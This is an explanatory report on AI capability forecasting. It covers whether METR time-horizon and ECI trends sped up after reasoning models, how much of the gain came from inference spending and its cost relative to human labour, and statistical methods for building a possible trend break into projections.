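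Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, their estimates were almost identical to the points on METR's chart. Their corrections mainly change the horizons of models in the 2-to-15-minute range, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential. The ECI, which doesn't use human times, also shows a speed-up.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability can show that progress has sped up, because none has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement, the way a degree Celsius always represents the same amount of warming. If each ECI point above 137 represented half as much improvement as a point below it, the reasoning models' 14 points a year would be worth 7 of the older points, and most of the change in slope would disappear.

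No statistical test on the scores can rule this out. Agreement between several measures helps, but the ECI, the mathematics index and the time horizon all rely on similar S-shaped curves, so they could share a distortion. The jump is harder to explain this way, because stretching or squeezing the scale can't change which model is ahead, and in December 2024 o1 scored higher than any non-reasoning model released by the end of February 2025.

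### One bend or continuing acceleration?

A trend that steepens a little every year can look like two straight lines when there are only a few points. Epoch AI's test for a bent line didn't compare it with smooth acceleration. The April 2026 study did, and several smooth curves performed well. The shortening doubling times that Greenblatt reported up to 2025 could come from either a break or smooth acceleration.

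METR's recent data can't show whether the trend broke in 2024. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to the data: steady exponential growth, two kinds of accelerating growth, and growth that eventually levels off. All four fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

| Curve | Average date for a one-month horizon | Average date for a 125-year horizon |
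|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Accelerating (power law) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Accelerating (quadratic) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never reached | Almost never reached |

The exponential curve had a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% range of 3.7 to 5.1. The analysis used mainly the newer data, which begin at about the time of the suspected break. Adding the older models produced a visible kink that a single smooth curve fitted poorly. This favours a fairly sudden change in 2024 over gradual acceleration since 2019, but it doesn't show the trend's shape after that change.

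AI progress at Anthropic shows signs of further acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a benchmark index called AECI had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Outsiders can't easily check the assessment's wider conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

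The public ECI scores show something similar. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The record across all companies rose by about 13 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, and by 18 points a year from then until June 2026. These rates depend heavily on which models begin and end each period, and the later periods last only about eight months.

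Epoch AI's straight line still fits scores from the reasoning era well. Claude Fable 5 scored only half a point above it. No model in the table beat that score between 9 June and 1 September 2026, while the line rose another three points. That pause was shorter than the 104 days between o1 and the next record, so it is not yet a reason to expect a slowdown.

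## How much of the speed-up came from inference spending, and can it last?

Most of the benchmark gains from the first reasoning models came from longer answers, which make each use of the model cost more. Higher spending explains much less of the growth in time horizons since then, because AI agents have stayed cheap compared with people doing the same tasks. Epoch AI suggested in 2025 that progress might slow once developers could no longer expand reinforcement learning faster than the rest of training. No clear slowdown of this kind had appeared by November 2026.

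### Better reasoning, or just more of it?

A developer pays for training once, however many people use the model, but pays for inference on every task. If a new model needs 30 times as many tokens, an answer that used to cost one cent will cost 30 cents. Two more increases of that size would raise the cost to $270. At some point the answer costs more than it is worth, so gains that depend on longer answers can't continue forever unless computation gets cheaper.

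In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Toby Ord estimated how much of the improvement came from inference spending. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its starting point. Epoch AI had already compared these models and credited about half of the improvement to training and half to extended thinking. But even with extended thinking turned off, the newer model wrote about twice as much as the older one, so some of the gain that Epoch AI credited to training came from longer answers.

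Ord corrected for this by plotting the reasoning model's score against the logarithm of the tokens it used, which gave a roughly straight line. Call that line $f(n)$. If the older model scores $s_0$ with $n_0$ tokens, and the reasoning model uses up to $n_1$, the total gain is

$$f(n_1) - s_0 = \big[f(n_0) - s_0\big] + \big[f(n_1) - f(n_0)\big]$$

The first bracket is the gain from reinforcement learning at the old answer length, and the second is the gain from writing more.

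| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longest answers on MATH level 5, a set of competition problems, used about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's answers. The share of the AIME gain credited to longer reasoning is probably too high, because the estimate assumes a straight-line trend, which can't continue down to a score of zero. When Ord tried sigmoid curves instead, longer reasoning still accounted for most of the gain.

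The split depends on which step is counted first, though. The older model had never learned to use long reasoning, so giving it 30 times as many tokens might have added only, say, 5 points on MATH level 5. Someone who counted that step first would credit longer answers with 5 points and training with the other 29. Ord agrees that training makes long answers useful. His percentages are better read as the share of the gain that requires extra spending on every task than as the share that training didn't cause.

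He also compared only one pair of models, from one company. Comparing successive reasoning models would be more informative, but outsiders can't separate the effect of extra reinforcement learning from that of other changes between releases. Epoch AI mentions one sign that models have also improved at a fixed reasoning length. The amount they can work out in a single pass, with no written reasoning, seems to be growing exponentially, although reinforcement learning doesn't seem to be the cause.

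### Cost as a share of the human cost

Two months later, Ord extended his argument to agents in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* He used a METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon grows with the spending limit per task, and divided the limit by the horizon to get an hourly cost. A human software engineer cost about $120 an hour on the same chart.

At their most economical points, xAI's Grok 4 cost 40 cents an hour and OpenAI's o3 cost $40. Near each model's longest horizon, Grok 4 rose to $13 an hour, GPT-5 to about $120, and o3 to $350. That is nearly three times the human rate, and o3 fails half the time on tasks of that length. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this moderate evidence that unsustainable growth in inference compute was driving part of METR's trend. He was cautious about the OpenAI figures because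 METR had estimated them from the price of o1, an expensive older model.

Ryan Greenblatt replied in February 2026, in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. Because a bigger job naturally takes an agent more tokens, he looks at the cost of the AI as a share of the cost of a person doing the same task:

$$\text{cost share} = \frac{\text{AI cost}}{\text{hourly wage} \times \text{human hours}}$$

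Suppose a person costs $100 an hour. A 5-hour task costs $500 in wages, so if an AI does it for $50, its cost share is 10%. If a newer model does a 10-hour task for $100, the total has doubled but the share is still 10%. If the 10-hour task costs $400 instead, the share rises to 40%, and only this rise counts as inference scaling in Greenblatt's sense. The AI's cost has grown eightfold because the task is twice as large and the AI uses four times as much compute for the same amount of work.

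The distinction matters to forecasters because only one of these changes can be repeated indefinitely. If AI keeps costing 10% as much as a person doing the same task, developers can keep moving to longer tasks without AI becoming less competitive. Once that share has risen from 10% to 40%, it can grow by only another factor of 2.5 before AI costs as much as a person.

Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 had come without inference spending rising relative to human cost. He thought some achievements, such as gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, were exceptions that probably depended on using far more compute relative to human cost. His curves aren't evidence for this view, because he drew them from invented data to explain the idea.

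### What METR's tasks cost

A commenter on Greenblatt's Redwood Research post, subtitled *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, suggested checking whether inference costs double faster than time horizons. If the time horizon doubles every four months and the cost per task doubles every three, after a year tasks are 8 times as long and cost 16 times as much, so the cost relative to task length has doubled.

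A more detailed analysis on Redwood Research's blog made a similar comparison using METR's public data. For each model, it looked at solved tasks close in length to the model's 50% time horizon. The median inference cost was roughly 3% of the human cost for current models, and this share hadn't risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours. Capping the spending on each task also made little difference to the trend. From 2024 onwards, horizons doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether agents had no cap or could spend only 1/32 of the human cost.

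These results differ so much from Ord's because he calculated an hourly cost by dividing the spending limit per task by the model's 50% horizon. That horizon depends partly on the model's successes at much longer tasks, and the limit has to be high enough to pay for those, so his method exaggerates the cost of a typical task. GPT-5 usually solved tasks of one to two hours for about $1.29, but Ord's method needs a limit of more than $10 per task to give GPT-5 a horizon in that range.

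The 3% figure covers only successful runs, and a model may succeed mainly on tasks that are cheap for it. If half of all attempts fail, each success comes with one failure on average. The cost per success is then 6% of the human cost if failures cost the same as successes, and 33% if they cost ten times as much. The analysis also had to estimate prices from total token counts, and METR used different scaffolds for different models. These problems affect the estimated cost ratio more than its trend, which stayed flat when the calculation included failures. So on METR's tasks, Greenblatt's view fits the evidence better than Ord's.

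*Expenditure on Agents* (2026), by Tom Cunningham of METR, offers a possible explanation for why cost shares stay low. Cunningham argues that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than a person or not do it at all. If that is right, raising the budget soon stops helping, and users have little reason to spend anywhere near the human cost.

Cunningham also derives how much a sensible user would spend. Let $V(E)$ be the value of the work that an expenditure of $E$ produces. The user should stop when another dollar brings in only a dollar of value, so $V'(E) = 1$. The elasticity, which is the percentage gain in value from a 1% increase in spending, is then

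$$V'(E)\,\frac{E}{V} = \frac{E}{V}$$

If a 10% increase in spending on agents raises the value of the work by only 1%, the best budget is a tenth of that value. Spending can therefore remain small even when the agents are very useful.

METR (2026) found the same pattern on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. From interviews with two regular contributors, it estimated very roughly that people need $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. After spending more than $10,000 on agent runs, it estimated that people start to do better than agents at a budget between zero and $3,000, depending on the model. Even with a large budget, the older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made only improvements that disappeared when METR retested them, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real progress.

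The cost share could still grow 33-fold, from 3%, before an AI cost as much as a person. Greenblatt guesses that in areas where answers are easy to check, doubling the time horizon might take eight times the compute. Paying a person to do the longer task would also cost twice as much, so the cost share would rise only fourfold. At that rate, raising the share to 100% would make horizons nearly six times as long. This would be worth about nine months of progress at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, and it could happen only once.

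### Was the faster trend a one-time catch-up?

Progress could still slow as reinforcement learning becomes more expensive to scale up. When developers first applied it to reasoning, it used so little compute that they could expand it enormously at little cost. Suppose pre-training costs $100 million and reinforcement learning costs $1 million. Spending ten times as much on reinforcement learning raises the total from $101 million to $110 million, an increase of 9%. Once both cost $100 million, the same tenfold increase raises the total from $200 million to $1.1 billion, an increase of 450%.

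Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, written by Josh You and published in May 2025, used this reasoning to predict a slowdown. OpenAI had released o3 four months after o1 and seems to have used ten times as much compute to train o3's reasoning. At that pace, compute for reasoning training would grow a thousandfold a year, while total training compute was growing about fourfold. Reasoning training would soon use as much compute as the largest training runs, and from then on it could grow only as fast as they did. The article predicted that this would happen within about a year and that progress in reasoning models might slow afterwards.

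The timing depends on how far behind reasoning training was. If the gap was $d$ orders of magnitude, closing it takes

$$\frac{d}{3 - 0.6} \text{ years}$$

because a thousandfold is three orders of magnitude and fourfold is 0.6. A gap of two would close in ten months and a gap of three in 15. The largest training runs were then above $10^{26}$ operations. DeepSeek's R1, which performed about as well as o1, had used about $6 \times 10^{23}$ for reinforcement learning, at a cost of around $1 million. OpenAI hadn't published a figure for o1 or o3, so You could only guess at the gap, but even a fairly large one pointed to a slowdown during 2026.

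He cautioned that developers might run out of suitable training problems even sooner. But he also said that better data and algorithms might have caused most of the progress so far, in which case progress could continue after compute growth slowed.

Measures of capability show no clear slowdown through late 2026. On 5 November, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still described the record ECI score as rising linearly, by 14 points a year since September 2024. Kinniment and colleagues published an estimated doubling time of 3.6 months later that month. This is between two estimates from METR's January update, about four months for models from 2024 and 2025 and about three months for models from 2025 alone, although METR has changed its tasks since then.

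This is evidence against the idea that fast progress depended on expanding reinforcement learning from a low base, but it isn't conclusive. Companies rarely publish how much compute they spend on reinforcement learning, so it's hard to tell whether its growth slowed when expected and something else kept progress fast, or whether it hasn't slowed yet. Ord thought that xAI had reached the point of equal spending with Grok 4 in July 2025, and that the other leading companies were close to it that October. If he was right, fast progress has continued for about a year after the expansion from a low base ended.

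Better algorithms are one possible reason. Epoch AI points to a study in which one reinforcement learning method gained more than twice as much as another from the same proportional increase in compute. The study used far less compute than o1 or o3, so it shows only how much the choice of method can matter.

A slowdown also wouldn't undo the gains already made. After two years of doubling every 3.6 months, the time horizon is about nine times as long as it would be if it had doubled every seven months. A forecaster who expects the old growth rate to return should still start from the higher level.

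### Limits on total spending

Inference budgets also grew from a low base, and the supply of chips limits how far they can grow. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running agents grows 4.6-fold a year. Even at that rate, if the number of tasks doubled in a year, the average budget per task could grow only 2.3-fold.

Some uses are growing much faster than that. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently been doubling about every month. At that rate, spending would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. A use that started at 1% of a company's capacity and doubled monthly would fill all of that capacity in about eight months, even if the capacity grew 4.6-fold a year. The growth therefore has to slow soon, though it could last longer if OpenAI's researchers are starting from much less than 1%.

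Money is another limit. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projects that the largest cloud companies' capital spending will exceed the cash coming in by the end of 2026. They can borrow to cover the difference for a while, and Epoch AI concluded in its case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute.

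These limits affect average budgets well before they affect records. A company that can't afford to give every customer a billion tokens can still use that many on one important proof. Larger budgets could therefore keep raising record scores after they stop improving everyday use. Ord compares this to Formula 1, where the cars show what is possible rather than what is practical.

### How fast the cost of a given score falls

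The cost of a given capability usually falls because developers find ways to get the same result from smaller models and fewer tokens, and because chips improve. In an example from Epoch AI, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more each, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

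*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader estimate by combining benchmark scores and token counts with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Its main result is that prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, but estimates vary widely.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in cost | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, main range | 5–10 times | 12–17 months |
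| The same study, lowest scores on GPQA Diamond | 1.7 times | 4.3 years |
| The same study, highest scores on GPQA Diamond | 31 times | 8 months |
| Earlier work on MATH 500 that they cite | 24.5 times | 9 months |
| Earlier work on AIME 2024 that they cite | 3.2 times | 2 years |
| Earlier Epoch AI work on the price per token | 10–1,000 times | 4–12 months |

The highest estimates of how fast prices are falling are the least useful here because they compare the price per token at equal performance, and a reasoning model may have cheap tokens but use many more of them. For this reason, Epoch AI no longer considers its earlier estimate ideal evidence. The cost of a whole benchmark run is a better guide to what users pay, but those estimates are also very uncertain. For SWE-bench Verified, Gundlach and colleagues had so few models that their range includes no fall in cost.

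Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly fall in prices to better algorithms, and most of the remaining decline to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. Competition can't keep reducing prices once profit margins are thin. Cheaper tokens also help less when they aren't the main expense. In METR's NanoGPT runs, for example, experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most attempts.

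Because costs are falling, forecasters can treat a high price as a delay. At the main rate, a capability that first appears at ten times the human cost will match the human cost in 12 to 17 months. By Ord's figures, which are probably too high, o3 at its longest horizon cost almost three times as much as a person. At the same rate, that gap would close in about six to eight months.

### Progress at a fixed price

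While the cost of reaching a given score fell, the cost of setting a new record rose 3- to 18-fold a year on the three benchmarks that Gundlach and colleagues studied. The questions on these benchmarks don't get longer, so the cost of having a person answer them stays the same, and the rise therefore counts as inference scaling even in Greenblatt's sense.

To see how much of the progress depended on higher spending, they measured the yearly improvement in scores (in log-odds) twice, once ignoring cost and once holding it fixed. They used models that offered the best score for their price.

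| Benchmark | Yearly gain, ignoring cost | Yearly gain at fixed cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1.30 | 0.68 | 48% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.10 | 0.89 | 19% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 2.60 | 2.20 | 15% |

About half of the progress on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending, but the share was much smaller on the other two benchmarks. These estimates are rough, especially for SWE-bench Verified, which had only 13 suitable models. When Gundlach and colleagues looked at only the seven models that set records on GPQA Diamond, adjusting for cost made no difference, but seven models are probably too few to separate the effects of cost and date.

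The AIME result looks very different from that of Ord, who attributed 92% of the gain on the same benchmark to longer reasoning. Both can be right because they cover different lengths of time. Ord compared a reasoning model with the model he took to be its predecessor, when long reasoning was new and expensive. Gundlach and colleagues followed prices for 19 months, long enough for cheaper models to catch up. On AIME, models with a 10-cent budget did about as well as models with a one-dollar budget had done three months earlier. Longer reasoning may have caused most of the first jump and later become unnecessary for reaching the same score.

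### Using expensive runs to train the next model

Training a new model on the best solutions from long runs also makes long reasoning cheaper, because it turns a recurring inference cost into a one-time training cost. Suppose a developer pays $10 each for a million long solutions, and the new model can then do similar tasks for $1 each. The developer has spent $10 million and saves $9 per task, so it recovers this spending after about 1.1 million tasks.

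Several companies have trained models in this way. Nvidia trained Llama-Nemotron Ultra on reasoning written by DeepSeek's R1, and Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on reasoning from o3-mini. Both companies then added reinforcement learning, but Microsoft's used less than 0.01% as much compute as pre-training. Epoch AI considered both models' benchmark scores impressive. In *The promise of reasoning models*, Epoch AI suspected that xAI had also used reasoning models' outputs to train the version of Grok 3 that doesn't use long reasoning, because that version did so well on AIME problems.

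These examples show that smaller or faster models can cheaply acquire abilities that another model already has. It is less certain that developers can keep improving the best models by repeating the process, because they publish little about how they train those models. The method should work best where a program can check the solutions, since training on wrong ones would teach the new model to make the same mistakes.

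Some of the saving may also exist only on benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that models trained heavily on other models' outputs seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Models below a certain size probably can't be good general agents, whatever their training data. The cost of doing real work may therefore fall more slowly than the cost of reaching a given score.

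## How do forecasters build a possible break into a projection?

A forecaster who suspects that a trend has changed has to decide when to revise the projection. Switching to a steeper line after one surprising result will sometimes mistake noise for a break, but waiting for proof can leave projections too low for a year or more. Forecasters have five main ways of handling this tradeoff.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Reaction to a break | Usual way to fail |
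|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting only recent data | Scores from the last year or two | One new line | Fast | Noise looks like a break |
| Mixing several trends | A few growth rates, each with a probability | A range of outcomes | Gradual | The true trend isn't on the list |
| Modelling the drivers | Forecasts of compute, staff and other inputs | A path that bends when the inputs do | Sometimes ahead of the scores | A driver is missing |
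| Forecasting at stated budgets | Scores at several budgets and levels of elicitation | A separate forecast for each | Fast if the break comes from larger budgets | Few older models have scores at large budgets |
| Judgment | Whatever else the forecaster knows | A shifted median and a wider range | Varies with the person | No data to set the width |

### Fitting only recent data

The simplest way to allow for a break is to drop the older models from the trend. In March 2026, Cotra concluded that she would probably have done better to forecast 2026 from the previous year alone instead of the previous seven. The choice makes a large difference to the forecast. Each projection below starts from the five-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, and adds 13 months of growth.

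| Models used | Doubling time | Projected horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 18 hours |
| 2024 and 2025 | 4 months | 48 hours |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 38 hours |
| All of 2025 | 3.5 months | 66 hours |

The last two rows cover the same year. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, made the 135-day estimate in August, and releases over the next four months raised the projection from 38 hours to 66. Growth may have sped up in the autumn, but the period is too short to distinguish faster growth from a couple of unusually good models.

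The noise grows quickly as the window shrinks. If $n$ models are spread evenly over $W$ years and scatter around the line with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of the fitted slope is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma}{W}\sqrt{\frac{12}{n}}$$

A shorter window has a smaller $W$ and fewer models. If developers release the same number of models each year, cutting the window from two years to one makes the error 2.8 times as large.

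A long window, by contrast, responds slowly to a change in slope. If releases are evenly spaced and a share $q$ of the window comes after the change, the fitted slope reflects only a fraction $3q^2 - 2q^3$ of it. For a break two years before the end of a seven-year window, that is 20%. If the doubling time had really fallen from seven months to four, the fitted doubling time would be 6.1 months. Real samples contain more recent models than old ones, so the fit responds somewhat faster than this.

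Economists have studied this trade-off for decades, because trends in inflation and growth also change unexpectedly. *Selection of estimation window in the presence of breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2007) showed that even a forecaster who knows the date of a break can often predict better by keeping some data from before it. The older data bias the estimated slope but make it less noisy. The smaller the break and the noisier the data, the more of the earlier data the forecaster should include. For AI, this favours a window that starts somewhat before 2024 over one that covers only the last few months.

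A single forecaster can use different windows of past data for different measures without noticing. In January 2026, Cotra predicted on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the ECI record would reach 169 by the end of the year, which is the record at the time, 154, plus about a year's growth at the recent rate of 15.5 points per year. For the time horizon, she started from the seven-year average growth rate. The ECI record in June was 162.5, close to the line she had projected, but her horizon forecast looked too low within weeks.

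### Mixing several trends

A forecaster who can't tell which trend will continue can keep both and give each a probability. Take the seven-month and four-month doubling times. After 13 months they give

$$5 \times 2^{13/7} = 18.1 \text{ hours} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 5 \times 2^{13/4} = 47.6 \text{ hours}$$

With equal weights and equal scatter around each trend, the median lies halfway between them on a logarithmic scale:

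$$\sqrt{18.1 \times 47.6} = 29 \text{ hours}$$

Neither trend points to 29 hours. It is just the value that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below.

The range of outcomes also depends on how far the best model usually is from its trend. Suppose the standard deviation around the trend is a factor of 1.5.

| Forecast | 20th percentile | Median | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-month trend alone | 13 hours | 18 hours | 25 hours |
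| Four-month trend alone | 34 hours | 48 hours | 67 hours |
| Equal mixture | 16 hours | 29 hours | 53 hours |
| Cotra's January forecast | 15 hours | 24 hours | About 40 hours |

Cotra's forecast resembles a mixture that gives the faster trend less than half the weight. With 25% of the weight on the faster trend, the median would be 21 hours.

Research on combining forecasts supports this kind of hedging. Bates and Granger (1969) found in *The Combination of Forecasts* that combining two forecasts of airline passenger numbers could produce smaller errors than either one alone. If two unbiased forecasts have the same error variance and a correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, averaging them multiplies the variance by $(1+\rho)/2$. At a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces the variance by only 10%. Two trend lines fitted to overlapping sets of AI models have highly correlated errors,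 so averaging them removes little noise.

Averaging the two lines helps more when the trend may have broken, because the long-run line is then likely to be too low and the short-run line may be too high. Pesaran and Pick (2011), in *Forecast combination across estimation windows*, found that averaging forecasts from windows of different lengths gave lower errors than using a single window for all but the smallest breaks. Stock and Watson (2004), among others, found in *Combination forecasts of output growth in a seven-country data set* that simple averages, which weight every forecast equally, often beat averages with weights estimated from past performance. Weights estimated from only a few past forecasts are mostly noise.

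### Updating on a new result

The mixture's weights should change as results arrive. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, two and a half months after Opus 4.5, looked like strong evidence for the faster trend. The two trends had predicted

$$5 \times 2^{2.5/7} = 6.4 \text{ hours} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 5 \times 2^{2.5/4} = 7.7 \text{ hours}$$

The weight of the evidence depends on how noisy the measurement is. METR's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the error is normal on a logarithmic scale, the interval is $2 \times 1.96$ standard deviations wide, so

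$$\sigma = \frac{\ln(66/5.3)}{3.92} = 0.643$$

The result was above both predictions, by these numbers of standard deviations:

$$z_{\text{slow}} = \frac{\ln(12/6.4)}{0.643} = 0.98 \qquad z_{\text{fast}} = \frac{\ln(12/7.7)}{0.643} = 0.69$$

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the result was under the fast trend than under the slow one:

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{0.98^2 - 0.69^2}{2}\right) = 1.27$$

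Even odds of 1 to 1 become 1.27 to 1, so the probability of the faster trend rises from 50% to

$$\frac{1.27}{1 + 1.27} = 56\%$$

With the new weights, the median for the end of the year rises from 29 hours to 32.

The update is small because the two trends' predictions were still only 1.3 hours apart, while the top of METR's interval was 12 times the bottom. A more careful starting value (5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.5 on the larger task suite) gives a probability of 55%. The interval's shape affects the result more, because it extends much further above 12 hours than below, and both predictions were below 12 hours. Estimating the noise from the lower side alone gives a standard deviation of 0.42, a likelihood ratio of 1.77 and a probability of 64%.

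A forecaster can use the same numbers to check a rule of abandoning the slow trend altogether after a reading of 12 hours or more. If the slow trend were true, noise would produce such a reading about 16% of the time, and the rule would raise a false alarm. If the fast trend were true, the reading would fall short of 12 hours about 75% of the time, and the rule would miss the break.

Waiting helps forecasters identify a break more than any single result does. A forecaster who gives the fast trend a 50% chance would need a reading exactly on that trend 21 months after the starting point to raise the chance to 95%. With half the noise, 10 or 11 months would be enough. METR's later estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time supports the fast trend much more strongly than the February result did, because it draws on several models and longer tasks.

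### Correcting the starting level

The update to 56% concerns only the slope. But the new result of 12 hours was also 1.7 times the 7 hours midway between the two predictions, and the forecaster has to decide whether to carry that difference forward. Restarting from 12 hours with ten and a half months left gives 34 hours on the slow trend and 74 on the fast one, with a midpoint of 50. Carrying the difference forward therefore raises the forecast from 29 hours to 50, while updating the slope's probability changed it by only 3 hours.

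Economists call this an intercept correction. *Intercept corrections and structural change* (Clements and Hendry, 1996) showed that adding the latest error to later forecasts can remove most of the bias after a lasting jump, even if nobody knows what caused it. But the correction also carries any measurement error forward. If the 12-hour estimate was 1.7 times too high by chance, every corrected forecast will be 1.7 times too high.

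A partial correction is usually safer. If models' true performance scatters around the trend by a factor of 1.5, the variance of that scatter on a logarithmic scale is 0.16, compared with 0.41 for METR's measurement noise. The best estimate is that $0.16/(0.16+0.41)$ of the difference, or 28%, comes from the model itself. Multiplying the forecast by $1.7^{0.28}$ gives about 34 hours. A more precise test would justify a larger correction, so forecasters could react faster without more false alarms.

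### Modelling the drivers separately

Trend fits and mixtures can reflect a break only after scores have changed, but forecasting the causes of progress can give an earlier warning. Todd did this informally in March 2025, when he argued that four drivers (pre-training, reinforcement learning, test-time compute and agent scaffolding) would all keep working through 2028. So far they have, but his numbers for them were still too low, so forecasters also need to know how much each driver contributes.

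Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a formal version around one driver, the compute that a company spends on research and development. In their model, the time horizon $Y$ depends on training compute $C$ multiplied by the quality of the algorithms $A$:

$$Y = F(AC)$$

Algorithms improve as researchers run experiments, which use compute $E$:

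$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

If $\beta$ is large, each improvement makes the next one much harder to find. If $\lambda$ is large, extra experiments help a lot. Over time, algorithms settle into growing at $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of experimental compute. Suppose that training and experiments keep constant shares of the total. Writing $g$ for growth rates and $\gamma$ for the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more training compute, the model becomes

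$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_{\text{compute}}$$

The horizon's growth rate is then proportional to that of compute. If compute growth falls by half, so does horizon growth.

This works only if $\gamma$ stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues tested that with two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because the models within each family differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. On logarithmic axes, the horizon rose with training compute in roughly a straight line, with a similar slope for each family. They estimate $\gamma$ at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8 if algorithms stay the same. The line flattened a little among the largest models, and two families are not much evidence.

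The forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, as reported by The Information. In that projection, spending grows at about the historical rate until 2028 and then more slowly. The model moves the date for a one-month horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the one-month horizon comes seven years later than in a simple extrapolation.

A slowdown delays later milestones more because more of the growth towards them happens after it begins. If horizons double every seven months until 2028 and every 14 months afterwards, a milestone two doublings beyond the 2028 level comes 14 months late, and one six doublings beyond it comes 42 months late.

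Whitfill and colleagues checked these results by changing the model in two ways. Adding human researchers made little difference, since halving compute growth still cut horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% originally. The results changed much more when they let the benefit of compute decline as compute grows, which increased the delay to a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

Compute growth may slow because larger projects take longer to complete. In 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Renting chips takes almost no time, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a new advanced chip factory takes four to five. At the 2025 growth rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that until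 about 2035. Training runs could keep growing at the old pace for another year or two if companies gave them a larger share of their compute.

But Whitfill and colleagues left inference compute out of their estimates, so their model can't predict faster horizon growth when token budgets grow faster. They also treated both compute and horizons as growing steadily from 2019 to 2025, so the model doesn't explain the faster growth since 2024. Leaving out inference compute also affects the projected slowdown. Suppose a quarter of past horizon growth came from larger inference budgets, and those budgets keep growing at the same rate. Halving the growth of research compute would then cut horizon growth by 37.5% rather than 50%.

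### Forecasting at stated budgets

A forecaster can account for inference compute directly by making a separate prediction for each compute budget and level of elicitation. Pimpale and colleagues did part of this with their low and high forecasts. A fuller version would fit one trend to scores at the usual budget and another to the gain from each tenfold increase in that budget, because the gain can grow from one generation of models to the next.

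Suppose a forecaster expects a score of 60 at today's budget and 70 at ten times that budget, and thinks there is a 40% chance that testers will use the larger one. The combined forecast is 64. If the result is 70, that forecast was too low, but a reader can't tell from it alone whether the forecaster misjudged the models or the budget. If the forecaster also kept the two separate predictions, a reader can see that the result matches the one for the larger budget. The forecaster then has no reason to make the trend steeper, which removes one source of false alarms.

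Many published forecasts don't state an inference budget. In a footnote to her January predictions on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra wrote that a precise forecast would have to state the largest inference budget allowed. Where it mattered, she assumed a budget comparable to what a person would charge for the same task. Like Cunningham, she thought that an AI usually does a task cheaply or not at all, so she didn't expect the budget to matter often. The evidence from METR's software tasks mostly supports this view, but AISI's hacking results don't, and a forecast of hacking ability without a stated budget could be several times too low or too high.

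The method needs older models' scores at large inference budgets. These rarely exist, and producing them now means paying for long runs on models that few people still use. The method also can't account for a future scaffold or training method that makes large budgets more useful.

### Feedback from automated research

AI itself could cause a different kind of break. Better models could speed up AI research, which would lead to even better models sooner. The trend would then steepen even if spending kept growing at the same rate.

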